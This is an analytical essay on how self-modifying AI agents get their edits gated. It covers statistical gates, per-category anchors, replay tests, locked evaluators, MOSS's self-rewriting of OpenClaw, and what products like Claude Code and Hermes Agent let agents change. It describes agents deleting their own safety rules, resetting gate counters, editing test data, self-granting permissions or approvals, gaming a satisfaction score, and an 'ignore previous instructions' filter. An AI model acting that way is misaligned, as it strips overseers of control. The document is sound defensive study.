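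Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program for numerical integration, where they could calculate the true quality of every setting. A simple gate with eight tasks per decision accepted at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs, while the statistical gate did so in none. But final success rose only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and the statistical gate needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% limit on each test, with no budget for the run, also accepted no bad changes and needed fewer evaluations than the statistical gate.

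In a set of artificial tasks, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the budget accepted a change that was no improvement, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the plain limit. But almost all the mistakes avoided involved changes with no effect, and the runs with a budget ended with worse agents because the gate rejected more good changes. A real improvement of moderate size had a 29% chance of passing at a 5% allowance, but less than a 5% chance at the tenth test's allowance.

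The gate was more useful when a small apparent gain disappeared on new data. In a loop that trained an image classifier, the gate accepted the first candidate, which was right on 3,941 test draws that the current model got wrong and wrong on 954 that the current model got right. The next candidate had looked 0.43 points better during development, but over 25,000 new draws the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it.

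Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on this method. Each decision leaves a certificate that records the verdict and how much of the error budget it used, so an engineer can audit the run later. The underlying theorems assume that the tasks and the evaluator don't depend on the agent, and Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when they do. On 52 real software bugs, the system solved four or five more than a control version with either of two strong models. But these live runs left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long, so the gain isn't evidence that the gate works.

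A change to an agent's code is easier to test than a change to one of its memories, and this affects the choice of which to let it edit. A new retrieval rule acts on every ticket, so a test on 200 old tickets may find dozens where the old and new rules lead to different answers. A note about one toaster may change the answers to only two of them, which is too few for a statistical test to show whether the note helped. The shop could test a code change on its own, but it would have to test memory edits in batches, for example by comparing the memory store before and after a night's consolidation.

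### Losses hidden by a rising average

So far the gate has looked at one overall score, which can rise while the agent gets worse at something important. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, divide the tasks into categories and accept an edit only if

average gain ≥ τ, and every category's score ≥ its anchor − η.

The name TAME stands for the four choices that define such a gate:

| Choice | Meaning | In the shop |
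|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, η | How far a category may fall below its anchor | Five points |
| Anchor | The earlier level that the gate compares each category with | The previous version, the version at the start, or the best level so far |
| Margin, τ | The smallest average gain worth accepting | One point |
| Evaluation data | The tasks used for the decision, and what the proposer learns about them | Hidden tickets, with only "accept" or "reject" reported back |

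The shop's gate described at the beginning rejects an edit if a single answer that used to be right is now wrong. That is too strict for an agent whose answers vary. If the agent used to get 140 tickets right and each has a 2% chance of going wrong by chance, a harmless edit passes only about 6% of the time.

A small tolerance solves this problem but can create a worse one. Suppose the shop tracks two categories, refusing unjustified refunds and answering ordinary questions. Ten edits each lower the first score by 0.05 and raise the second by 0.07, so each raises the average by 0.01.

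| Edits accepted | Refusing refunds | Ordinary questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

If the gate compares each edit with the previous version, all ten pass because none exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, yet the agent ends up 0.50 worse at refusing refunds. If it compares them with the original version instead, the first edit passes and the second fails, because 0.80 is below the limit of 0.85, so the total loss cannot exceed 0.05. Hamm and Zhang list several existing systems that compare only with the previous version, including Self-Harness with its regression test.

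Comparing each edit with the best score so far also protects improvements made along the way. In one of their examples, a category's score rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and then a series of edits lowers it in exchange for gains elsewhere. It ends at 0.325 when the gate compares each edit with the previous version, 0.496 when it compares with the starting version and 0.781 when it compares with the best score. The overall average falls across the same three rules, from 0.650 to 0.578 to 0.458. A company has to decide which losses it would accept for a higher average.

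These limits assume exact scores. With noisy ones, the possible loss grows to η + 2ε, where ε is the largest likely error in a category's score:

ε = √[ln(2Km/δ) / (2n)].

K is the number of categories, m is the number of versions under test, n is the number of tasks per category, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. For six categories, two versions, 100 tasks per category and a 5% chance of failure, ε is about 0.18. This raises the guaranteed limit on the loss from 0.05 to 0.40, and a guarantee covering many decisions would be weaker. The margin also has to exceed the noise. In simulations that met every condition of the theorems with 100 tasks per category, the gates accepted one edit in 18,000 runs.

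Hamm and Zhang therefore used smaller margins in their experiments with language models, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. Qwen3-4B repeatedly rewrote one prompt for six categories of math task. They tested five gates, each in 15 runs of 50 decisions. They counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 0.2 below its starting level at any point in the run.

| Gate | Average gain | Runs that lost a category | Lost at the end |
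|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if the score rises | 0.44 | 7 of 15 | 0 |
| Average with a margin | 0.40 | 6 of 15 | 0 |
| Categories compared with the previous version | 0.34 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Categories compared with the start | 0.37 | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| Categories compared with the best level | 0.34 | 0 of 15 | 0 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, while none of the 30 runs anchored to the start or the best level did. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered the geometry score from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired every such loss, so a test of only the final prompt would have missed them. If the shop used each accepted version to serve customers until the next one replaced it, some customers would still have been served by a version with such a loss.

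The researchers chose these tasks because improving one often hurt another, and 12 of the 13 losses involved geometry, so the rate of loss would probably be lower on tasks that conflict less. The experiment also can't show that comparing with the starting version works better than comparing with the previous one, since neither method lost a category in runs with only four or five accepted edits. The evidence for that comes from simulations with up to 300 decisions. When categories conflicted strongly, comparing with the previous version lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, while comparing with the starting version did so in under 1%.

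One further experiment started from an already strong prompt. Without a margin, the average fell by more than 0.02 at some point in seven of ten runs. A margin of one standard error prevented this in all ten runs without measurably reducing the final gain. In a second experiment, with ten tasks per category, the gate's estimate of the gain was 6.8 points too high when the proposer had seen the tasks and 4.6 points too high when it hadn't. Using 40 tasks per category helped more than hiding them, reducing the error to about one point in both cases.

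### Replaying old cases

The Self-Healing Harness, built by Tayebati and colleagues, is a more practical way to protect earlier successes. After a failure, the agent writes a rule for itself, and a gate outside the agent tests the rule by replaying up to three sessions with that failure and up to two protected sessions. The rule stays if it raises the relevant measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowers no measure by 0.05 or more in any session.

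The gate used replay to decide on 803 rules. It accepted 420 and rejected 383, including the 211 mentioned earlier that fixed the original failure but damaged something else. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept 631 rules, a third of which caused damage that showed up in replay.

Two protected sessions are too few to reveal most side effects, so some of the 420 accepted rules probably did harm elsewhere. Some of the 211 rejected rules may have been harmless, because the agents behave somewhat randomly and the researchers didn't check whether a second replay would give the same verdict.

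Replay was not always possible. On Terminal-Bench it would have meant rebuilding the whole computing environment for each rule, so the gate used the next three sessions instead and kept a rule if the failure became rarer. This weaker check rejected no rules on that benchmark, and it can't detect damage to other tasks.

Agents with the harness scored higher than the same agents without it in all 16 comparisons, although only two of the differences were statistically clear. No experiment let an agent keep its rules without testing them, so the gains may come mostly from the rules themselves rather than from the testing.

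Approved rules can also do harm together. Tayebati and colleagues tracked five combinations of model and benchmark over time. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the harness was 1.7 points ahead in the first quarter of the tasks but 1.6 points behind in the last. Over the same period, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The longer list may have distracted the model, or some rules may have contradicted others.

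With five combinations, chance alone would produce a trend this strong about one time in ten, and GPT-5.6 Terra kept its advantage on the same benchmark with 47 rules. Still, the example exposed a weakness in the harness's second safeguard, which replays stored cases under all active rules together. It flags a problem only when a single case drops by at least 0.05, so it misses a small loss spread over many new tasks.

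### Whether better gates produce better agents

Stricter gates make fewer mistakes, but they don't always produce a better agent. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main study and ran each gate eight times in four settings. With 16 tasks per decision, a gate calibrated on earlier data ended 2.1 points below the simple rule. Another gate, which chose an edit on half of the tasks and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 points below. Chance could explain either difference. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on question classification, ending 7.4 points below the simple rule with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.

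One likely reason is that useful edits were rare and came early. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. A strict gate with 16 tasks can reject the one useful edit. The simple rule was also less risky than it looks. It reused the same tasks, so if the current version had scored high by luck, that score may have kept later edits out. Hu and Tang saw signs of this but did not isolate the cause.

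The study did not include PACE in this comparison, and it covered only instructions on tasks with clear answers. By contrast, Hamm and Zhang say the developers of a gate called SAGE report that it had higher final scores than the simple rule in all 20 of their settings. The final score also misses losses that occur during a run and are later recovered. In Hamm and Zhang's comparison of five gates, every lost category had recovered by the end, and the simple rule had the highest gain. In their separate test of the simple rule, however, six of the 40 runs in which the proposer had seen the gate's tasks ended with a lost category. The simple rule and a good final test may work well for a company that tests overnight and ships one finished version, but a company whose agent changes while it serves customers has more reason to use a stricter gate.

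A small independent check is worthwhile in either case. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 tasks that the loop had never used for selection. The check used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm an improvement of three or four points.

### Safeguards that seem to do nothing

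A gate whose measurements are all correct can still let an agent remove its protections against misuse. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave an agent notes containing login details for several apps, some belonging to another user. Four written rules told the agent not to use the other user's details. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the rules were each enough to prevent misuse on their own.

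Deleting one of several overlapping rules therefore had little effect while the remaining rules still worked, causing new misuse in 1.6% of the risky tasks. Deleting the last adequate protection caused new misuse in 42.2% of them. An audit of four risky tasks would detect the first kind of deletion about 6% of the time.

When the safety rules made little difference to the agent's success, the simple gate left the agent unprotected in five of six runs, while the significance test left it unprotected in none. The result was different in a simulated computer-maintenance job, where the rules used up steps the agent needed for its work. Deleting a rule there brought a real improvement, and larger tests detected it more reliably. When one rule lowered success by 15 points, the agent stayed protected in all six runs with a 20-task gate but ended up unprotected in all six with a 40-task gate.

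The lost protection became visible when the researchers took final agents that were still safe with DeepSeek and ran them on the weaker Qwen3-30B. Agents from gates without a significance test misused the login details in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for agents from the gate with one. The gap was small on stronger models. In most of these experiments, the researchers proposed one deletion per round, so the results show how gates respond to such edits, not how often agents suggest them.

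The shop's 200-euro refund limit can similarly appear in both the prompt and the payment code. If the agent deletes the limit from its prompt, the test results don't change, because the payment code still blocks refunds above the limit. The deletion matters only if an engineer later moves payments to a system without that check.

A gate can test for this by removing each remaining safeguard in turn and accepting the edit only if the agent stays safe every time. So and colleagues found that, with the login details, this kept all six runs protected without reducing success. It also kept the runs protected in the maintenance job, but success was 35 points lower because the agent had to keep rules that slowed it down. The method also requires someone to list the safeguards first.

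### Failures outside the test

All these gates accept or reject an edit based on its scores on a sample of tasks, and many failures don't appear in the sample. If one ticket in 1,000 involves a dangerous problem with an appliance, a test of 200 tickets has an 82% chance of containing none. An edit could ruin the agent's answers to such tickets and still pass every gate described here.

A bad evaluator is more dangerous than a small sample, because more data makes the gate more likely to reach the wrong decision. The shop's verifier counts a return as handled once a label exists. With enough tickets, PACE would approve an edit that creates more labels for people who aren't entitled to them. Wu and colleagues say that error budgets cannot make up for a wrong objective, contaminated test data or an altered evaluator. In TAME, an evaluator whose scores are off by at most β adds 2β to the possible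 loss in a category. The guarantee is void if nobody knows how large the bias is, which is often the case when a language model does the scoring.

A change can also cause harm that the evaluator doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues found that agents with harmless memories became less cautious, which would not show up in a score for correct answers about returns. To detect this, the shop would have to add requests that the agent should refuse, and treat them as a category with its own anchor.

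Even a sound test can reject a good edit if it relies mostly on old tickets. The agent has worked at the shop for five months, and the shop changed its returns policy two months ago. In tickets from the first three months, staff accepted returns of kitchen appliances after three weeks, and the evaluator treats those decisions as correct. New retrieval code that favours the fourteen-day rule would fail on these tickets. Such a test would reject the repair for the coffee-machine error, and a larger sample of the same tickets would make the rejection more certain.

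## Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

A gate with hidden tickets, an error budget and a separate limit for refunds protects the shop only if the agent can't edit any of them. The scoring script and the acceptance rule are the obvious files to lock. Other parts need the same protection because they also affect which changes survive:

- **Test data.** If the agent changes a staff verdict from "refund refused" to "refund paid", even an untouched script will produce a wrong score.
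- **The gate's records.** An error budget depends on a count of the tests already run. An agent that can reset the count gets unlimited attempts.
- **The log.** The next proposals and next month's test tickets both come from it.
- **Permissions.** An agent that can grant itself write access can remove every other lock.
- **Saved versions.** Rollback is useless if the agent can overwrite the copy that the shop would restore.

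These, along with the evaluator and the gate, usually make up the protected core, the parts of a system that the agent cannot edit. The proposer must also be unable to read the hidden tickets, since it could then write edits to suit them.

The core is larger than this list suggests. Suppose the scoring script uses the same date library as the agent, and the agent changes the library to accept more date formats. The script then counts some wrong dates as right, although nobody edited it. If changing a component can change how a protected part works, that component needs protection too, and so does anything that can change it. Followed strictly, this rule would soon cover the operating system and most of the harness. The shop can limit this spread by giving the evaluator its own copies of everything it uses and running it on a machine that the agent can't write to. Only the agent's answers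 should reach that machine.

A locked core can still be wrong, so a person has to fix the verdicts on old tickets when the returns policy changes. The agent can report a bug in the scoring script or draft the repair, as long as someone else applies it. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026), a developer's account of running coding agents in long loops, draws much the same boundary, with people keeping control of the goal, the agent's authority and the measure of success.

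### Locks inside and outside the harness

An instruction in the prompt is the weakest way to keep an agent from changing the gate. Anthropic says that written instructions to Claude Code, its coding agent, affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows. The program checks separate permission rules before it runs a tool.

That is a real barrier, but it covers only the request that the program checks. Anthropic warns that once a user approves a shell command, the command can write anywhere the user's account can, unless sandboxing is on. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system applies to a command and every program it starts. According to a University of Vermont guide, users can't override a block that an administrator has put in the permission rules, but they can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

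Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how much a check on tool calls misses. From 64 software projects, they collected 607 rules that an operating system could enforce. Enforcing 83% of the rules required the operating system, and checks on tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of violations. The violations they missed took indirect routes, such as a script that the agent wrote and later ran.

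An agent that may rewrite its harness creates a more basic problem, because it can also rewrite any check inside the harness. The shop's 200-euro limit is safe only if the payment code runs as a separate service, outside the files the agent can edit. Shaket (2026) argues more generally in *Agent harness engineering* that abilities can move into the model, but infrastructure has to enforce permissions, isolation and policy. Red Hat, which published the article, sells such infrastructure, but the argument doesn't depend on whose product a company buys.

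### How MOSS rewrites a working assistant

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. MOSS, a system by Cai and colleagues, repairs OpenClaw's source code in response to failures in its conversations.

They argue for going this far because the harness determines some things without the model, such as which conversation a message belongs to and the order in which automatic steps run. Suppose two customers write to the shop at the same moment and the session code swaps their threads after the model has answered. Each customer then gets a correct reply to the other's message. No prompt or memory can prevent this, because the fault occurs after the model has finished. The argument is sound for such faults. Cai and colleagues expect them to make up a growing share of failures as harnesses get more complex, but don't measure how common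 they are.

MOSS starts by collecting evidence. A scheduled scan looks for badly handled passages in recent conversations, and users can flag others. By default, a batch closes once it holds eight excerpts. An outside coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, then works through seven stages, each in a separate call:

1. **Locate.** Read the failures and write a diagnosis, without proposing a fix.
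2. **Plan.** Name the root cause, the files to change and the parts to leave alone.
3. **Review the plan.** Approve it, or reject it as misdirected or too narrow.
4. **Implement.** Write the code.
5. **Review the code.** Compare it with the plan.
6. **Evaluate.** Score four to seven points per task as missing, weak, adequate or strong.
7. **Decide.** Declare the batch fixed, ask for another round, or conclude that the model or the harness design can't do better.

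Before the sixth stage, MOSS builds the new version and runs it on the batch in temporary containers. A container packages a program with its files and isolates it from the rest of the computer. These containers have no access to the live assistant or its stored data. MOSS repeats each task several times to expose unstable results. Running the new version can reveal faults that a reviewer would miss when reading the code, such as two parts of the program interfering with each other.

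If the result is good enough, the assistant tells the user, who must authorise the replacement. A supervising program outside the assistant then starts the new version and checks its health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row are clean, the supervisor makes the change permanent. Otherwise it restores the last version known to work. Conversations, memories and login details are stored outside the container, so they carry over.

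The health checks test whether the program is running and responding. They would detect a crash, but not an assistant that starts approving every refund.

### The evidence for MOSS

Cai and colleagues tested one full cycle on four office tasks, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model. A score of 0.75 counts as a pass, and each figure is the average of three attempts.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
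| Audit of service deadlines, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Audit of service deadlines, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Check of restocking jobs, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Check of restocking jobs, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.61 |

All four scores rose, but only one reached a pass. The scores come from two tasks, each in two languages, which served as both the failures to repair and the test. The result is decent evidence that MOSS can repair a failure it has been shown, but it is no evidence about new tasks or tasks that used to work. The trial runs don't include the latter, which is a serious gap because a third of the rules that fixed their target failure in the Self-Healing Harness damaged something else.

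The repair also had little to do with routing or mixed-up sessions. OpenClaw had been bundling several lookups into one shell command, which returned jumbled results, and its answers were incomplete. MOSS added 177 lines of code in three files. One part blocks the bundled commands. Another adds a hint to certain tool results, which, like a prompt, works only if the model follows it. Cai and colleagues did not test whether a sentence in the prompt telling the agent to make its lookups one at a time would have worked as well.

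### What a user can judge

A user deciding on a MOSS update can ask to see the plan, the changed code, the build log and the scores. Most people who talk to an assistant on Slack can't assess 177 lines of its tool-handling code, but they can judge whether the original failure matters to them, whether the new answers are better than the old ones, and whether this is a convenient time for a restart. An approval request should therefore show old and new answers side by side, including answers to tasks the old version handled well. An engineer or an automatic check should look for security holes and side effects.

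The signal MOSS gives the user is also less informative than it appears. If no score has improved for several rounds, the system changes the verdict from "more work needed" to "converged" and offers the best version so far, so "converged" can mean either that the failure is gone or that progress has stopped. The user also hears the result from the assistant, whose summary of the change may be wrong.

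In the published test nobody judged anything, because software approved the replacement automatically so that the benchmark could finish.

### Whether MOSS can edit its own gate

Parts of MOSS's gate are well protected. The programs that run the trials, replace the assistant and restore the old version are all outside the assistant's container. The supervisor also looks up which version to restore in a separate record, not in the replacement request, so a faulty request can't make it restore the wrong version.

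Other parts are closer to the code that MOSS edits. The service that runs the seven stages and issues the verdict is inside the assistant's container. MOSS also adds its control functions to OpenClaw's gateway, the program that handles incoming messages, and the gateway writes the file that triggers a replacement. The coding agent works only "within the scope it is given", but Cai and colleagues don't specify whether that scope excludes the service and the gateway. If it doesn't, one approved edit to the gateway could let the assistant request later replacements without anyone's approval.

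The approval has a similar weakness. A user normally approves by telling the assistant, which then runs the approval command with the same shell tool it uses for other work. The paper doesn't describe any check that a person asked for the approval. An assistant that misread "sounds good", or followed an instruction hidden in an email, could run the command by mistake. The shop could avoid the problem by having staff approve changes in a separate program, with a password the assistant doesn't have.

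### Proving limits before code loads

An agent can change how it works without access to all its source code. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) presents ext, a harness from the University of Texas at Austin in which agents write small policies for their own execution. A verifier must prove that each policy satisfies a set of rules before the harness loads it.

The model for this is eBPF, a part of Linux that lets users run their own programs inside the kernel, where a bad program could crash the machine. *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (Trail of Bits, 2023) explains that this is safe enough to allow because eBPF programs use a restricted form of code and an algorithm checks each one before it runs.

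Wang and Akella's example is compaction, the condensing of a conversation that has grown too long. Most coding agents compact at a preset point, even if the agent knows it is halfway through a delicate repair. In their demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5, limited to 100,000 tokens of context, built a social-network server once with Claude Code's usual compaction and once with ext's. Wang and Akella conclude that the timing of compaction decides whether such a build finishes. They ran each version only once, so luck could also explain the difference.

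An invented policy shows what a proof can do here. Let p be the share of tests that the agent's program currently passes, and let the policy compact the conversation when it fills a fraction T of the available space:

T = 0.6 + 0.2p.

Suppose the rules require T to stay between 0.5 and 0.9. Since p is always between 0 and 1, T is always between 0.6 and 0.8. The verifier can prove this for every possible conversation from the formula alone, whereas a test covers only the conversations someone tried. If the policy instead divided by the number of failed tests, the verifier would reject it, because that number can be zero.

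In the same way, a verifier could prove that a new retrieval policy for the shop always finishes, returns at most ten notes and never calls the payment tool. It couldn't prove that the ten notes are the right ones, or that the model will answer correctly after reading them, since the proof covers only the policy. Unlike a Gödel machine, a verifier like ext's only has to prove that a policy stays within limits, so the shop would still need to test whether the policy helps.

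Even proofs that a policy stays within limits have drawbacks. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program in an ordinary programming language will ever do some forbidden thing. A sound verifier therefore accepts only what it can prove, so it has to restrict the language and reject some harmless programs. The rules can also be incomplete. For example, a compaction policy might satisfy a limit on length by dropping every mention of a rejected return. A bug in the verifier, the rules or any function that a policy may call can also let a bad policy through, and Linux's own verifier has had such bugs, so all of these belong in the protected core.

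### What current products allow

Widely used agents already write some of their own memory. The Claude Code entry in this table follows Anthropic's documentation. The entries on what the other agents store come mainly from *Self-improvement*, an outside reading of their source code, so some details may have changed.

| Agent | What it stores by default | What limits its other writes |
|---|---|---|
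| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Memory files | Protected paths, and a second model that reviews riskier actions |
| Codex (OpenAI) | A memory file, a user profile and skills | Approval settings and a sandbox |
| Hermes Agent (Nous Research) | Two short memory files, and skills | A fixed memory tool that can write only to those two files |
| OpenClaw | A searchable index of past sessions | Little in early versions, though outside software can add limits |

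Claude Code comes closest to separating content from mechanism. In its default mode for interactive use, the agent can edit its memory files and ordinary files in the project folder without approval. Edits to protected paths go to the second model, called the classifier, even if the user has written a rule allowing them. These paths include most of Claude Code's settings, the project's version-control data and files that other programs run when they start. Anthropic evidently considered indirect ways to change a protected part, since a line added to a start-up file takes effect the next time a user opens a terminal.

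The classifier also protects other parts of the core. By default, it lets the agent read its session transcripts but not write to them. It also blocks the agent from disabling automatic checks on code, approving its own proposed changes, or typing into its own interface, which the classifier treats as an attempt by the agent to change its own permissions.

Claude Code can extend its own harness by writing "mods", add-on code that the program loads. An installed mod can approve some actions that the user's rules would otherwise block, which makes mods part of the permission system. The folder where Claude saves mods is on the protected list.

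Anthropic doesn't present the classifier as a guarantee. The classifier considers limits the user states in conversation, such as "don't deploy", but these can be lost when the harness condenses the conversation. A written rule isn't lost this way. When a developer runs Claude Code from a script with no person present, it currently denies by default any action that would need approval, unless the developer has allowed that action in advance. Users can also choose a mode that skips nearly all checks, even for protected paths, but Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments.

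Codex updates its memory in a background job that waits about six hours between runs. The job's prompt forbids it to edit the raw session records, but the prompt can't enforce that rule. The job also deletes memories whose source records are gone, so it must keep track of which memories came from which sessions. The shop's engineers needed that information to clean up after a bad lesson. For other actions, *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* (2026) describes approval settings that range from suggestions to full automation, and limits that the operating system enforces on file and network access.

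Hermes Agent can write to memory during a conversation, but its two files hold only 2,200 and 1,375 characters, and a new entry doesn't appear in the prompt until the next session. A filter rejects entries with hidden characters or phrases such as "ignore previous instructions." The filter would accept "offer a refund early, customers rate it highly," because nothing in that sentence looks like an attack, and the agent could store it without human approval.

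Cai and colleagues list Hermes Agent among the systems that never edit their harness. But their references describe a companion project that evolves Hermes Agent's system prompts and code, and keeps a new version only if it passes all the software's tests and stays within size limits. So MOSS may not be the only system to make such edits outside the laboratory.

OpenClaw is the most cautious of the four about memory, since it indexes old sessions instead of writing lessons from them. But early versions had unrestricted access to files, according to ET Newsroom, a University of Texas site. An agent with that access could presumably have changed its own settings. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA announced in March 2026, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with rules for files and network connections.

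### What each control can stop

No single control covers every kind of bad change, and most work better for code than for memories.

| Control | What it stops | Main cost | Use for memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Any edit to a locked file, deliberate or accidental | People must maintain whatever they lock | Can lock chosen notes, but can't tell good new notes from bad ones |
| Verification | Code that could break a stated rule | Writing the rules, and losing some harmless code | Can check a note's size, format and source, but not its truth |
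| Human approval | Changes that a person can recognise as bad | Staff time and delay | Practical for a few broad rules, not for thousands of notes |
| Staged release | Most of the harm from a fault that the tests missed | Running two versions, and waiting | Requires a separate memory store for each version |
| Rollback | Further harm once someone has found the fault | Losing later improvements | Restores old notes, but loses everything learned since |

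Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, because people who see the same harmless request fifty times a day tend to stop reading it. This is partly why Claude Code lets users approve safe commands in advance. The shop should ask for approval only for changes that affect every ticket.

Staged release means giving the new version to a few customers first. Suppose the shop handles 400 tickets a day, a new version gives a wrong answer on one ticket in 50, and the shop finds out a week after the release. By then, the new version will have given an average of 56 wrong answers if every customer has it, or about three if 5% of customers do. But with 5% of customers, the first error would take an average of two or three days to appear, instead of about three hours, so the shop would have to wait longer before trusting the new version.

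MOSS has no such stage. Each copy of OpenClaw is a single assistant tied to one set of conversations and memories, so running two versions side by side would mean splitting or moving that data. The shop can divide its customers more easily, but if both versions write to the same memory store, any bad notes the new version writes will also reach the old version's customers.

Shared memory also weakens rollback. When MOSS restores an earlier version of the program, the memories stay, including any that the faulty version wrote. Keeping them is sensible when the fault is a crash within seconds of starting, but after a week of wrong answers, the restored program would be working with the faulty version's memories. The restored code can also still contain the bad edit if that edit is older than anyone thinks. In the tampering audit, some flagged edits lasted from the first ten rounds to the end.

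Lam and colleagues propose a framework that would check each memory update for consistency and access rights before making it permanent, though this would slow updates. The design is untested, and the consistency check needs something reliable to compare each update with. In the shop, a note about the thirty-day period would pass if the only other notes on the subject agreed with it.

The shop's staff can supply that reference by keeping the official returns policy in a file with ordinary permissions that let the agent read it but not change it. Engineers could have the harness add the policy to the agent's context whenever a customer asks about a return. The agent could still store what it learns about customers and appliances, but its nightly job couldn't merge the policy with an older one or delete it.

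## Five proposals for where the line should go

The read-only policy file protects the shop's official rules, but the shop still has to decide what else its agent may change without asking. Researchers, developers and regulators have given roughly five answers, which are easiest to compare on particular cases. Suppose the agent proposes three changes in one week:

- **A refund lesson.** The nightly job stores the note "if a customer complains twice about the same appliance, refund without asking for a receipt." This changes content.
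- **A forgetting rule.** The agent writes new code for the nightly job that deletes complaints more than 90 days old. This changes the mechanism, because the present code has no rule about age.
- **A new failure log.** The agent rewrites the logging code so that similar failures share one line with a count. This also changes the mechanism, and a rejected return would no longer have a line of its own.

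Each change has a benefit. The lesson spares annoyed customers from searching for paperwork, and the new log is quicker to read. As for forgetting, Lam and colleagues cite evidence that limiting what an agent retains can cut computing costs and protect privacy without making it less useful.

### Memories only

The case for letting an agent edit only its stored content runs as follows:

1. People can read stored text and restore an earlier copy of it.
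2. A mistake that people can find and undo does limited harm.
3. New code could disable the safeguards that people use to find mistakes.
4. The agent should therefore edit its memories and nothing else.

Several systems come close to this rule. In a comparison by Cai and colleagues, Hermes Agent and GenericAgent edit their skills and memories, while SkillClaw edits only skills. The Self-Healing Harness, which has an outside gate, also limits the agent to editing text. Tayebati and colleagues chose text partly because people can inspect and reverse the edits, and partly because the method then works with closed models.

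However, Tallam points out that a reviewer can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions. Lam and colleagues add that an error in a fixed database affects only the retrieval that returns it, whereas errors accumulate in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting. The shop's staff might find the refund lesson reasonable and notice only a month later that customers without receipts had learned to complain twice.

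The shop could restore the whole memory store, but that would also discard useful lessons and wouldn't recover the refunds it has already paid. A gate is a better answer because it tests a lesson before the lesson becomes permanent. But a gate can test new code too, which weakens the case for letting the agent change only text. Reversibility isn't a reason to allow only memory changes either, since Ren and colleagues describe changes to tools and control logic as easier to reverse than retraining a model.

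The risk that new code will disable a safeguard is a stronger reason for this rule. This risk matters most to a company that can't isolate its agent's code properly, and such a company has good reason to allow only memory edits.

Even then, stored text can have some of the same effects as the code that the shop refuses. If the agent stored the lesson "complaints older than 90 days are no longer useful," the nightly job might delete the same complaints that the code would have deleted.

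### Bounded settings and replaceable parts

A slightly wider permission adds some control over how the agent uses its notes:

1. Some faults lie in the procedures, and no stored note reliably repairs them.
2. Designers can foresee many useful adjustments and test their limits beforehand.
3. A change within those limits can't rewrite the rest of the harness.
4. The agent may therefore edit its memories, change settings within fixed ranges, and replace components that fit a fixed interface.

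EvolveMem applies this to retrieval settings, and MemCodex applies it to single memory functions. The ext harness requires a proof that each new policy obeys its rules.

However, limiting a setting doesn't limit its consequences to the same degree. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a legal analysis from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The personnel department uses the vendor's configuration screen to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The risk to applicants may have changed, even though nobody has changed the code or the training data.

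The designers could test the extreme values of each setting before they allow the range. This is practical for a few settings. Ten settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of lowest and highest values, which a company might test automatically. Thirty settings have more than a billion, and the worst combination may include values between the extremes. A short list of settings is therefore much safer than a long one, even if every range looks harmless by itself.

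For the forgetting rule, the designers could let the agent set a retention period between 60 and 365 days and exempt complaints about dangerous faults. The agent could then choose 90 days without writing any code. If the designers never thought of a retention period, the agent would have to ask.

### Everything except a protected core

Some developers would rather fence off the safeguards and leave the rest open:

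1. Useful repairs can lie anywhere in the harness, and nobody knows in advance where.
2. Tests will catch most harmful changes if the agent can't alter the tests.
3. A company can keep the evaluator, gate, permissions, logs and saved versions out of the agent's reach.
4. The agent may therefore edit everything else, and the gate decides which edits last.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and MOSS both roughly follow this design, although some of MOSS's control code is uncomfortably close to the code it edits.

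Cai and colleagues defend letting agents edit their code as well as their memories by calling source code a "strict superset" of what text edits can achieve. In principle, stored text can compute just as much, though code edits do achieve more in practice. But allowing more kinds of edits also allows more bad ones. Wang and Liu's memory agents did better when an edit could change one function than when it could change the whole design.

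Tayebati and colleagues keep the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases and the record of accepted rules away from the agent. They acknowledge that this doesn't protect against changes whose harm their tests don't measure, which is the main worry, or against an agent that makes its behaviour persist by some other route. They also say they assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the system.

The refund lesson could pass this way. If the evaluator measures customer satisfaction, refunds without receipts will raise the score, and the lesson will get through an untouched gate. Defenders can fairly reply that the evaluator is at fault, and that a memory-only agent with the same evaluator would keep the lesson too. The shop can add test tickets where the right answer is to refuse. But the more kinds of edit the agent can make, the more kinds of harm those tickets have to cover, so this proposal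 depends more on good tests than a narrower permission does.

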